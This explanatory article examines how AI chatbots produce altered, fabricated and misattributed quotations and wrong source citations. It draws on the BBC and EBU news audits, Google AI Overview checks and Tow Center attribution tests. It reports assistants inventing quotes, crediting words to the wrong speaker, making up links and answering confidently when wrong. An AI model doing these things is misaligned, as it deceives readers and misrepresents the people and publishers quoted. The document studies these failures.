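# Fabricated and misattributed quotations in language model answers

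## What an exact quotation is and how a language model produces one

A verbatim quotation repeats a source's exact words in the same order. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, readily write quotations in answers about news, law, history and books, but the quoted words are sometimes wrong. There are a few kinds of error, and one line of film dialogue can illustrate them all.

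In the last scene of *Casablanca* (1942), Rick Blaine tells Captain Renault, "Louis, I think this is the beginning of a beautiful friendship." A chatbot quoting that line might write "Louis, I think this is the start of a beautiful friendship", which is an altered quotation because it replaces "beginning" with "start". It might give Rick the line "Louis, from tonight we fight on the same side", which is a fabricated quotation because nobody in the film says it. Or it might reproduce the sentence exactly but credit it to Renault, which makes it a misattributed quotation. A less noticeable error is to leave out the quotation marks, as when a chatbot writes that the film ends with the beginning of a beautiful friendship and doesn't show the reader that the phrase is borrowed.

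The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, list the same four faults in their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), with examples from real answers. Gemini quoted a description of Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" that does not appear in the source it cited. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the cited page correctly attributed the words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. An evaluator at the American broadcaster NPR complained that Perplexity mixed direct quotations and paraphrases without quotation marks. It can be hard to tell an altered quotation from a fabricated one. Justin Trudeau said of the American tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do", and ChatGPT quoted him as saying "stupid trade war". The toolkit classifies this as an altered quotation, though the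 two phrases share only the word "stupid".

### What the marks promise

A writer who uses quotation marks vouches for the speaker's exact words, and not only for their sense, as in a paraphrase. Readers can then judge the speaker directly instead of relying on the writer's summary. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court gave this as the reason quotations lend authority to a piece of writing. It also explained that a false quotation can be particularly damaging because readers may believe the invented fact, and even if they don't, they may think worse of the person for having said such a thing.

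The case is relevant to chatbots because it concerned a quotation that was partly real. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued the journalist Janet Malcolm over a profile that quoted him as predicting that his colleagues would call him the greatest analyst, after Freud, who ever lived. Malcolm's tapes contain the boast that ends the passage, "analysis stands or falls with me now", but not the prediction. Malcolm answered that she had taken notes of conversations she did not record.

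The justices let Masson's suit go ahead, but they refused to treat every changed word as a falsehood, because reporters tidy grammar and interviewers who work from notes have to reconstruct what the speaker said. They held that an alteration matters for libel if it materially changes the meaning. That rule is sensible for deciding who owes damages, but a reader who wants to copy the words into an article or a legal brief needs the stricter standard of the same words in the same order.

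People misquoted things long before chatbots. "Play it again, Sam" is probably the best-known line attributed to *Casablanca*, but no one in the film says it. Ilsa says, "Play it, Sam. Play 'As Time Goes By'." The wrong version is so familiar that Woody Allen used it as a title. Most people who repeat it are honestly mistaken. They remember the scene and its mood, and supply words that fit.

### One token at a time

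A language model produces quotations the same way it produces any other text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. More precisely, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the textbook's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then samples, picking one of these words at random in proportion to its probability. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text and the model computes new probabilities, including 0.77 for "the". This repeats until the answer is finished.

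The example is itself a quotation from Douglas Adams, and it continues "all the fish". With the textbook's illustrative numbers, the program writes "all the" with probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about a third of the time. Otherwise it writes a different continuation that is still good English.

Quotation marks are tokens like any others. An opening mark after "Churchill told the Commons" makes words that resemble a speech by Churchill likely to come next. Many assistants can also search the web and place a document's text before the model, a step known as retrieval. This is a separate operation, and writing a quotation mark does not trigger it.

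Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced how one very small model matches quotation marks. They trained models on Python code, where a string that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. They forced most of the connections in each model to zero so that they could follow the remaining ones by hand. An early layer detects the opening mark and its type. A later layer copies the type forward, and the model closes the string to match. This mechanism has nine connections and does not use the text between the marks. A large chatbot is vastly more complicated, so the example only illustrates how a model can handle quotation marks correctly without checking the words inside them.

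### Where the words come from

If the marks fetch nothing, the words must come from somewhere else, and there are three possibilities.

A language model can produce an exact quotation from text it has memorised. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, and for some passages this makes each next token very likely once the passage has begun. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives Bible quotations and software licences as typical cases, because the training data contain so many copies of them. If a misquotation circulates more widely than the original, a model may well memorise the misquotation instead. Something similar probably happened with ChatGPT's Trudeau quotation. The evaluator at Radio-Canada noted that several news outlets had described Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid" trade war, and suspected that ChatGPT's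 version came from those reports.

Another possibility is rebuilding from gist. The model does not reproduce the exact sentence, but its training has left plenty to work with: what the speaker thinks about the subject, how formal the speeches are, which phrases keep turning up. The output is new wording with the right sense and style. This is close to what the interviewer with incomplete notes does, except that the interviewer knows which parts are reconstruction and can drop the quotation marks. (Prashanth and colleagues use "reconstruction" for something narrower, namely the completion of predictable patterns such as a run of increasing numbers.)

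The remaining possibility is that the model copies the quotation from its context, the text available to it while it answers, including the user's question and any retrieved documents. This is safer, but the model still writes the copy token by token and can make mistakes. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to reproduce passages exactly from contracts, scientific articles and code in their context. The typical errors were replacing a word in the middle of a passage with a plausible wrong one and continuing past the point where the quotation should have ended.

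Even the largest models can make mistakes when copying repetitive text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro long strings of two symbols to copy, and lists of measurements to convert into Python. All three made mistakes on a substantial share of these inputs, and on longer ones the rate of perfect copies often fell well below half. Wen and colleagues argue that a model keeps its place in the original by matching the last few tokens it has written to an earlier spot in the text, rather than by counting, and then continues with whatever followed there. When the text repeats itself, several spots match, and the model can continue from the wrong one. The researchers chose repetitive strings on purpose, so their failure rates don't show how often models miscopy ordinary prose. Models would presumably have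 the same trouble quoting a contract full of near-identical clauses or a speech with a refrain.

A memorised verse, a rebuilt remark and a copied clause look the same on the screen, with identical quotation marks and equally fluent prose. A single quotation can also begin as one of these and continue as another.

### Edit distance and the effect of length

To measure how wrong a quotation is, researchers often use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Counted in words, the altered version of Rick's line has a distance of 1, because "start" has replaced "beginning". "Play it again, Sam" is also at distance 1 from "Play it, Sam", because it adds "again". Mae West's line in *She Done Him Wrong* (1933) is "Why don't you come up sometime and see me?", which people usually quote as "Why don't you come up and see me sometime?"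 The misquotation uses the same words in a different order, and its distance is 2 because "sometime" must be deleted from the middle and inserted at the end.

The number depends on whether the edits are counted in characters, words or tokens. It also doesn't measure changes in meaning. The European Parliament declared that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". In Perplexity's version, the criteria "remain unmet". The distance is five words, and the change turns a statement about the EU's rules into a verdict on Turkey. Deleting only "not" from the original would have reversed its meaning at a distance of one word. "Near-verbatim", the usual term for a text within some small number of edits of the original, therefore describes only wording, and it means little unless the number is given.

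Length works against exactness. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed on the condition that all the earlier ones came out right:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If every token has the same chance p of being right, this is simply pⁿ.

| Chance that each token is right | 10 tokens all right | 50 tokens all right | 200 tokens all right |
|---|---|---|---|
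| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |

Fifty tokens is a fairly long sentence or two. By this arithmetic, a model that gets 99 tokens in 100 right would still make at least one error in about 39 of every 100 quotations of that length. About 31 of those 39 would have exactly one wrong token. The typical failure would therefore be a passage that looks right but has one wrong word, which is much harder to notice than nonsense.

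This is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and some tokens are riskier than others. Zhang and colleagues measured the margin by which a model scores the correct next token above the highest-scoring alternative. The margin is large for most copied tokens, and errors are concentrated where it is small. In a more realistic 50-token passage, 48 tokens might be almost certain to be correct and two might each have a 50% chance, which gives the model about a one in four chance of reproducing the whole passage correctly. The model also predicts each token from the text it has already produced, so one wrong word can lead to others.

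A language model may be almost as likely to produce an exact quotation as a slightly altered one. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B, which Meta released in 2023, the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and computed the probability of several continuations. Fitzgerald's exact words had a probability of 0.1431, or about one in seven, and a slightly wrong version had a probability of 0.1477. Some programs always choose the most likely next token instead of sampling. Such a program would write the wrong version of this passage every time, even though the model had plainly memorised it.

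### Producing a quotation and naming its source

The discussion so far concerns producing the words of a quotation, given a speaker or a subject. People often confuse this with a second task, naming the speaker, article or publisher of existing words. Skill at one is weak evidence of skill at the other. In the Svyrydenko case, ChatGPT quoted the words correctly but attributed them to the wrong speaker. An assistant can also link to the correct article and misquote it.

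A language model produces the name of the person quoted the same way it produces the quotation, as a string of likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model gives a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" is in the text, to "Darwin". This works for a famous book because the training data connect the title and the author many times. The data may not connect a sentence from last week's local paper with the person who said it, but some name will still be the most likely.

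Whether the name or the quotation comes first probably matters. When an answer opens with "As Einstein said", the model generates the next words based partly on Einstein's name, so they tend to sound like him whether or not he said them. When the quotation comes first, the model generates a name that fits the words, which favors a well-known person who often spoke on the subject over the obscure person who actually said it.

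Quoting a source accurately and identifying the source of a quotation also need different tests. Asking an assistant where a genuine excerpt comes from doesn't test whether it would have quoted the excerpt correctly, because the researcher has already supplied the words. Checking a quotation's wording against its source doesn't test whether the assistant could have identified that source from the words alone.

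## The BBC and EBU studies: how often assistants misquote news articles

Public broadcasters have twice tested how accurately AI assistants quote the news. In both studies, journalists asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot questions and compared the answers with the articles they cited. The BBC published the first study, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, in February 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) then joined the BBC for a larger study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which came out in October 2025. The two headline figures for misquotation, 13% and 12%, measure different things.

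### The BBC study

The BBC took 100 questions from topics people had searched for on Google over the previous year, such as "What caused the Valencia floods?" On December 5 and 6, 2024, its researchers put them to all four assistants with the instruction "Use BBC News sources where possible." The BBC normally blocks these assistants from its website but lifted the blocks for the test. Forty-five BBC journalists then reviewed 362 answers on subjects they knew well, without being told which assistant had produced each answer. The reviewer had often written the cited article. The journalists found significant problems of some kind in 51% of the answers.

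The BBC reported that 13% of the quotes sourced from its articles were altered or missing from the article cited. That figure divides eight faulty quotations by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotations. If those answers contained 124 quotations in total, the error rate per quotation would be about 6%. If one answer contained two of the faulty quotations, fewer than eight answers were affected. So 13% is the highest that either the share of faulty quotations or the share of affected answers could have been in this sample.

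The sample is also very small. Even if the eight faults were in eight different answers, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of underlying rates that fit the data) would run from about 7% to 23%. Every assistant except ChatGPT produced at least one of the faults, but eight cases are weak evidence of which assistant quotes best.

One of the altered quotations came from a statement by the family of the singer Liam Payne after his death. The family wrote that "Liam will forever live in our hearts" and remembered his "kind, funny and brave soul". Perplexity's version was "Liam will live forever in our hearts" and "kind, loving, and brave soul", with the word "always" added. Few readers would notice the changes, and the meaning is nearly the same, but Perplexity replaced the family's word "funny" with a blander one.

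A quotation missing from the cited article may be real but come from another source, so a reader who checks only the linked page can't tell whether it was fabricated. In an answer about the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley, Perplexity quoted a police source as saying that he had been dead "for a number of days". The words were in a different BBC article from the one it cited. In an answer about shoplifting, Copilot quoted the phrase "days of action", which was in none of the articles it cited. Some of the surrounding details seem to have come from a police website that Copilot didn't cite.

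The count of eight includes quotations that were altered or missing from the cited article, but not real words credited to the wrong speaker. For example, Perplexity said the UK's Covid-19 inquiry had called the early response in Wales "passive, slow and disjointed", but the words came from Kirsten Heaven, a lawyer for bereaved families. The BBC discussed this case as a failure to separate opinion from fact.

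### The EBU study

The EBU study involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They all used the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?", translated where necessary. They collected the answers between May 24 and June 10, 2025, and 271 journalists reviewed them. Of the 2,709 answers to core questions, 1,053 contained at least one direct quotation.

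For each of these, a journalist judged whether the quoted words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. A "significant" problem was one that could materially mislead the reader, and "some" problems meant smaller flaws. The EBU published the counts for each assistant, which give these percentages:

| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant problems | Some problems | No problems | Don't know |
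|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 60% | 4% |
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 71% | 3% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 34% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 62% | 2% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 28% | 55% | 5% |

The EBU's headline figure is that 12% of answers with quotations had significant problems with them. Another 28% had smaller problems, which also matter to anyone who wants exact words. The line between the two ratings is close to the Supreme Court's test of material change in *Masson*, and a journalist could reasonably have given Payne's "loving" the milder rating although the quotation is wrong. The two ratings add up to 40%. Some of the smaller problems may have concerned the speaker or the punctuation, so 40% isn't a rate of wrong wording, but it is probably a better guide than 12% for a reader who plans to copy a quotation into an article.

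Gemini did worst by a wide margin. Only about a third of its answers with quotations were rated free of problems, and journalists answered "don't know" for another 10%. That may be because Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to an article, so journalists had nothing to check the quotation against.

Copilot's 4% represents just eight answers, but the gap between it and Gemini is too large to be due to chance. The gap may be partly explained by Copilot quoting less. It tended to write shorter answers, and only 28% of them contained a quotation, compared with 46% of Perplexity's. An answer with one short quotation has fewer opportunities for error than an answer with five.

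This matters for interpreting the 12%, because the EBU counted answers rather than quotations. An answer with one badly wrong quotation among six counts once, and so does an answer in which all six are wrong. Suppose that each quotation has the same independent chance q of a significant fault and that an answer contains k quotations. The chance that the answer has at least one such fault is then

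1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A rate of 12% for answers corresponds to about 4% for individual quotations if each answer contains three, and to 12% if each contains one. The study's counts are not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

The change from 13% to 12% doesn't show an improvement or any other trend, because the two studies counted different things. The BBC counted every altered or missing BBC quotation, however minor the change. The EBU counted only significant faults, but it also included quotations attributed to the wrong speaker and quotations from other publishers. The languages and products changed as well. The BBC did compare its own results across the two rounds on several broader measures, and the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. It left direct quotations out of that comparison, which covered only things it had measured in similar ways both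 times.

### Three wrong quotations in one answer

Some broadcasters also asked their own questions about local news. On May 29, 2025, the BBC asked Perplexity, "Why did Birmingham bin men go on strike?" Refuse collectors in the English city were in a dispute with the council over pay and the removal of the Waste Recycling and Collection Officer job. According to the passage of the answer that the EBU reproduced, drivers' pay could fall from around £40,000 to £32,000. The passage contains three quotations, each linked to a BBC article, and all three are wrong.

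Perplexity wrote that the union had called the plans an "assault on wages and working conditions". The phrase is not in the cited articles, and the BBC could not find it anywhere else. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity then quoted a council spokesperson as saying, "We have taken measures to support Birmingham City Council employees". The BBC could not find that quotation either. Both are easy to believe because a union and a council might well say such things in a strike, although a council spokesperson would more naturally say "our employees".

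The remaining quotation has a real original. Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the Unite union, had spoken to the BBC about the pay cuts, and Perplexity's version follows her sentence phrase by phrase:

| Graham's words in the BBC article | Perplexity's version |
|---|---|
| "The bottom line is that" | (omitted) |
| "our members can't afford to have" | "Our members cannot withstand" |
| "savage pay cuts" | "drastic pay reductions" |
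| "of up to £8,000" | "of up to £8,000" |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" |

Only seven of Graham's 21 words remain, and the edit distance is 14 words. The amount of money and the order of the ideas are exactly right, but nearly all the distinctive words are gone. "Savage" implies an accusation that "drastic" doesn't, and "compensation" suggests a payment, while "mitigation" could include other ways of softening the cut.

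Perplexity seems to have reconstructed the quotation from its gist, even though it linked to the article that contained the original. The journalists saw only finished answers, so they couldn't tell whether the model had Graham's full sentence in its context or only a summary. The link made the quotation look more reliable than it was. A reader could have caught the error by opening the article, but most people wouldn't. Feedback from the journalists in the EBU study suggests that checking one answer in full could take several hours.

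The 12% figure covers only the core questions, so it excludes the Birmingham answer. Even if that answer had been included, it would have counted as only one faulty answer.

### Trudeau's trade war and Svyrydenko's deal

Radio-Canada's evaluator suspected that ChatGPT took the quotation "stupid trade war" from news reports. Those reports put only "stupid" in quotation marks, and "trade war" is the reporter's own description. ChatGPT put all three words in quotation marks, which attributed the reporter's words to Trudeau. If the evaluator is right about the source, ChatGPT could have produced this false quotation even while copying every word correctly.

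The error would also be hard to catch, because someone who searched the web for the phrase would find it in reputable news stories and would have to notice where the quotation marks were. It began before any AI was involved, when the outlets condensed what Trudeau said. Even the EBU's version of the original, "It's a very stupid thing to do", may not be exactly what he said in English, because it appears in a comment that the project translated from French.

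Translation makes quotations harder to check throughout the study. Eighteen of the 22 broadcasters asked their questions in languages other than English, and many of the questions were about English-speaking politicians. A Finnish answer can't reproduce Donald Trump's English word for word, so it can only match the translation in a Finnish article. Checking is easier when the source and the answer share a language. Radio France, for example, had its own transcript of a satirical segment about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute, and could show that Gemini had changed the tense of a joke and added "non, non" to the end.

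ChatGPT's answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, by contrast, quoted the phrase "balanced and fair" correctly and cited the right source. Its only mistake was to attribute the phrase to Volodymyr Zelensky instead of Yulia Svyrydenko. A program that searched the cited page for the quoted words would have missed this error. To find it, someone has to read the surrounding sentence and see who is speaking.

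Gemini made a similar error elsewhere in the EBU study when it credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the view that the AI revolution would not have happened without the chip maker Nvidia. VRT had been quoting Tom Simonts, a financial economist. Such mistakes are particularly awkward for a public broadcaster because they present a source's opinion as the broadcaster's own. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* also includes misleading descriptions of a speaker in this category. Its example is an answer in which Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that the person was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance.

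Assistants attributed Svyrydenko's words to her country's better-known president, and Heaven's to the inquiry at which she spoke. Such errors would be expected if models tend to supply the most likely name, but a few examples chosen for illustration can't establish that they do.

### How the design affects the numbers

Both studies asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting. The EBU, for example, wrote "Use NPR sources where possible." Ordinary users rarely write this, and it may have led the assistants to credit the named broadcaster with things it hadn't published. But the broadcasters had lifted their technical blocks, and the EBU had picked questions on which most of them had published something. Both conditions should make accurate quotation easier than in normal use. It's unclear which effect is larger.

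The judges worked for the broadcasters whose articles they were checking, so they knew the stories and could find the originals. In about two-thirds of the answers with significant quotation problems (87 of 128), the assistant had cited the judge's own organization for a faulty quotation. But the broadcasters also have an interest in the result. They want more control over how AI companies use their work, and in both studies they call for action from regulators.

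The EBU hid the assistants' names from the journalists, and project teams rechecked every problem that a journalist had rated significant. The recheck would remove false alarms but wouldn't catch errors that the journalist had missed. Bias is a smaller worry for quotations than for criteria such as context, because anyone can compare the quotation with the article. Whether a problem is rated "some" or "significant" is more open to judgment. In a small test during the earlier study, the BBC found only moderate agreement among its reviewers.

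The studies' biggest limitation now is their age. The EBU tested free versions with default settings, so ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran Gemini 2.5 Flash. The BBC's earlier test had used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default by the time the EBU study came out. The companies have since released much stronger models, which may well quote more accurately, but neither study tested them.

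### Newer tests and Google's AI Overviews

The EBU (2025) said in its October 2025 press release it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. A brief search in December 2026 found no further round of the study and no newer measurement of direct quotations in news answers. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results.

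Other recent tests measure whether chatbots endorse falsehoods. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got worse results when it asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, and several models repeated misinformation. A chatbot could do perfectly on either test and still misquote the articles it used.

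The largest recent study of whether AI answers match their sources examined AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above some search results. The EBU had considered including them in its study but found that Google often didn't show one for questions about current news. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and collected 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited.

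The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Petrova (2026) described this as about one claim in nine in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. For 4.1% of the claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages conflicted with one another. For instance, one overview contained the claim that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, but according to its sources, the spacecraft flies around the Moon without entering orbit. For the other 7.0%, the retrieved text didn't address the claim.

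Human annotators checked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, so the automated judging seems sound. The 7.0% may still be somewhat too high, because Xu and colleagues left out pages from social media and video sites, which they could not collect reliably. The overviews cited YouTube more often than any other site, so some claims that appeared to lack support may have had it in a video. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of a source had little to do with whether the claims matched it, so a link to a respected newspaper is weak evidence that an overview has represented the newspaper correctly.

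The choice of unit makes a large difference here too. The overviews contained about 13 claims each on average, so if the 11% of claims that were unsupported were scattered at random, nearly four in five overviews would contain at least one. Unsupported claims probably cluster in the worse overviews, which would lower that share. Still, the rate for whole answers could be much higher than 11%, and the rate for claims can't sensibly be compared with the EBU's 12%.

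More importantly, Xu and colleagues checked claims rather than quotations. Their method rewrites each statement as a self-contained fact before checking it, which can discard the original wording. Perplexity's false quotation from Sharon Graham could become the claim that Graham said Unite's members couldn't cope with pay cuts of up to £8,000. The BBC article supports that claim, so the checker would be right to accept it, even though Graham never said the words Perplexity put in quotation marks.

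## The Tow Center tests: naming the source of a genuine excerpt

The BBC and EBU journalists checked the quotations in chatbots' answers against the news. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism instead copied real passages from news articles, pasted them into chatbots and asked where they came from. The chatbots' answers were usually wrong.

The center published its results in two *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) articles. *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (November 2024) tested only ChatGPT's search feature, which was then new. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) tested eight tools.

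### ChatGPT in November 2024

For the 2024 test, the researchers chose 20 publishers. Some had licensing deals with OpenAI, some were suing it, and some had no relationship with it. The researchers took one passage from each of ten articles per publisher, or 200 in all. When they pasted a passage into Google or Bing, the original article had to appear in the top three results. They counted an answer as entirely correct if it gave the right publisher, date and web address.

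ChatGPT's answers were partly or entirely wrong for 153 of the 200 passages, or about 77%. Only seven answers expressed doubt, with phrases such as "it's possible" or "I couldn't locate the exact article". Failure is much easier to notice with a traditional search engine, which either highlights the matching words or shows that there are no results.

One passage came from a letter to the editor that the Orlando Sentinel published on November 19, 2024. ChatGPT attributed it to "What Trump's Win Means for LGBTQ+ Rights", an article Time had published ten days earlier. According to CJR, more than a third of ChatGPT's responses contained incorrect citations like this one.

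The same question could also produce different answers. The researchers asked twice about a passage from a Washington Post article of October 8, 2024. The first time, ChatGPT credited it to The New York Times, with the wrong date and no link. The second time, it named the Post, gave the correct article and date, and supplied a working link. CJR thought the likely cause was temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. That may be right, but the search could also have returned different pages the second time. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they saw only the answers.

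### Eight tools in March 2025

In February 2025, the researchers ran a larger test on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok. As before, they used ten articles from each of 20 publishers and picked passages that Google could find easily. They gave every passage to all eight tools, for a total of 1,600 queries.

In each query, the researchers asked for the article's headline, original publisher, publication date and web address. They scored only whether the tool gave the correct article, publisher and address. An answer with all three right was "correct". An answer was "correct but incomplete" if some were right and the rest were missing, such as one that named the right article and publisher but left out the link. It was "partially incorrect" if some were right and others wrong, such as one that named the right article and publisher but invented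 the link. An answer was "completely incorrect" if all three were wrong or missing.

Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source in 115 of 200 responses. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, never declined to answer, and signaled a lack of confidence in only 15 of its 200 responses.

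ChatGPT made 134 errors in the 2025 test, down from 153 in the 2024 test, but this is weak evidence of improvement because only the 2024 scoring counted a wrong publication date as an error.

Copilot's ranking depends heavily on how refusals are counted. According to a breakdown by the technology site TechSpot, it declined 104 of its 200 queries and got 66 completely wrong, which is a third of all its queries but more than two-thirds of the 96 it attempted. A refusal takes up some of the user's time, whereas a wrong source can end up in print, so it seems reasonable to give Copilot some credit for declining. The more expensive versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the cheaper ones but also more wrong ones, mainly because they tended to give a definite answer when they could have declined.

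### How a real passage gets the wrong source

Search engines and chatbots find pages with crawlers, programs that browse the web and collect its content. A publisher can ask particular crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. The request isn't legally binding, but reputable crawlers generally follow it. If a chatbot's crawler follows it, the chatbot's search may be unable to find the original article.

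ChatGPT did far worse on passages from publishers that blocked it. The 2025 test included 70 of these, and Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) reports that ChatGPT answered three fully and four partially, and got the other 63 at least partly wrong. TechSpot puts ChatGPT's fully correct answers at 28% of the 200, or 56. That leaves 53 fully correct answers for the 130 passages from publishers that allowed access, or 41%, compared with 4% for those that didn't. A gap this large suggests that blocking matters, though publishers that block crawlers may also differ from the others in other ways.

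Crawler blocking can't fully explain the failures, because 71 of ChatGPT's 134 errors concerned publishers that had not blocked it. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, which relies on Microsoft's Bing crawler, but Copilot declined more queries than any other tool. Ten publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. Licensing deals didn't guarantee accuracy either. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner, Hearst, has a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified just one of the newspaper's ten passages.

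Conversely, some tools identified passages from articles they should not have been able to access. Perplexity's free version recognized all ten passages from paywalled National Geographic articles, although the magazine blocked Perplexity's crawlers. CJR suspected that Perplexity had ignored the block but acknowledged that a chatbot can also learn about an article from other pages that refer to it.

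A chatbot can also name the wrong source when it finds a copy of the article. In 2024, ChatGPT attributed a passage from a New York Times feature about an endangered whale species to DMS Retail, a website that had plagiarized the entire text. The Times had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, but DMS Retail's copy was still available. In 2025, ChatGPT cited Yahoo News for a USA Today article that Yahoo had republished by agreement. USA Today also blocked ChatGPT. Blocking can make this kind of misattribution more likely because copies remain available when the original is not.

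Chatbots sometimes cite a copy even when they are allowed to read the original. MIT Technology Review allowed OpenAI's crawler, but ChatGPT credited one of its articles to Government Technology, which had syndicated it. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of the ten passages from the Texas Tribune, a Perplexity partner. A reader who opens such a link will find every word of the passage on the page, so checking the wording won't reveal the mistake. A syndicated article usually names its original publisher, but the plagiarized whale story did not.

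A chatbot that can't read an article may also use other coverage of the same story. When the Tow Center asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to summarize a New York Times article, Atlas instead summarized reports from The Guardian, The Washington Post, Reuters and the Associated Press. For an article in PCMag, whose owner, like the Times, was suing OpenAI, it combined tweets, syndicated copies and related coverage. CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) describes both cases. They involved summaries rather than quotations, but someone who takes a quotation from such a summary could easily credit it to the wrong outlet.

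Chatbots can also invent the link. News addresses follow patterns, such as a site name followed by a date and a few words from the headline, so a model can write a convincing address for a page that has never existed. In the 2025 test, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's responses also included links to error pages. Grok often made up the link even after identifying the right article, which left readers with a correct attribution that they couldn't easily confirm.

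CJR counted fabricated and broken links together, so some of the 154 may once have worked. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to separate the two by looking up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They examined links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links didn't work, and 3% to 13% of all links were both dead and missing from the archive. Rao and colleagues concluded that the dead links missing from the archive had probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real pages.

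These rates are much lower than Grok 3's, but the tasks differ and the study didn't include Grok. A system answering a research question can cite any page that supports its answer, whereas the Tow Center's task had only one right article. Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool for checking whether links worked, and the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. The tool doesn't fix misattribution, since a working link can still lead to the wrong article.

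Finally, a chatbot may guess because its search failed or because it didn't search at all. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) explains that an automated system decides whether a question is worth the time and expense of a search, and that the companies don't disclose how this system works. In January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and ChatGPT denied that it had happened. When the Tow Center asked the same question on January 5, two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

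A model can produce a plausible publisher, headline and date without a search result. This may account for some of the errors in both audits, but the researchers couldn't tell how many because they knew only that the tools had search features.

### Exact matching and rewritten queries

A search engine can find the source of a passage by looking for the same words in the same order. This requires no understanding of the passage, and a single unusual phrase is often enough to identify the article.

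Chatbots often don't search for the user's exact words. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question before sending it to an outside search provider. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about the latest drugs that target CCR8, a protein of interest in cancer treatment, and ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". This is a sensible way to learn about a subject, but when the task is to trace a passage, it can discard the exact wording, which may be all that distinguishes the original from other articles on the same subject.

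The Orlando Sentinel error would make sense if ChatGPT searched in this way. If the letter was about gay and transgender rights after the election, a search for that subject could easily bring up the Time article, a real page from a well-known magazine that seemed to fit. ChatGPT would then make the error if it didn't check whether the letter's words were on that page.

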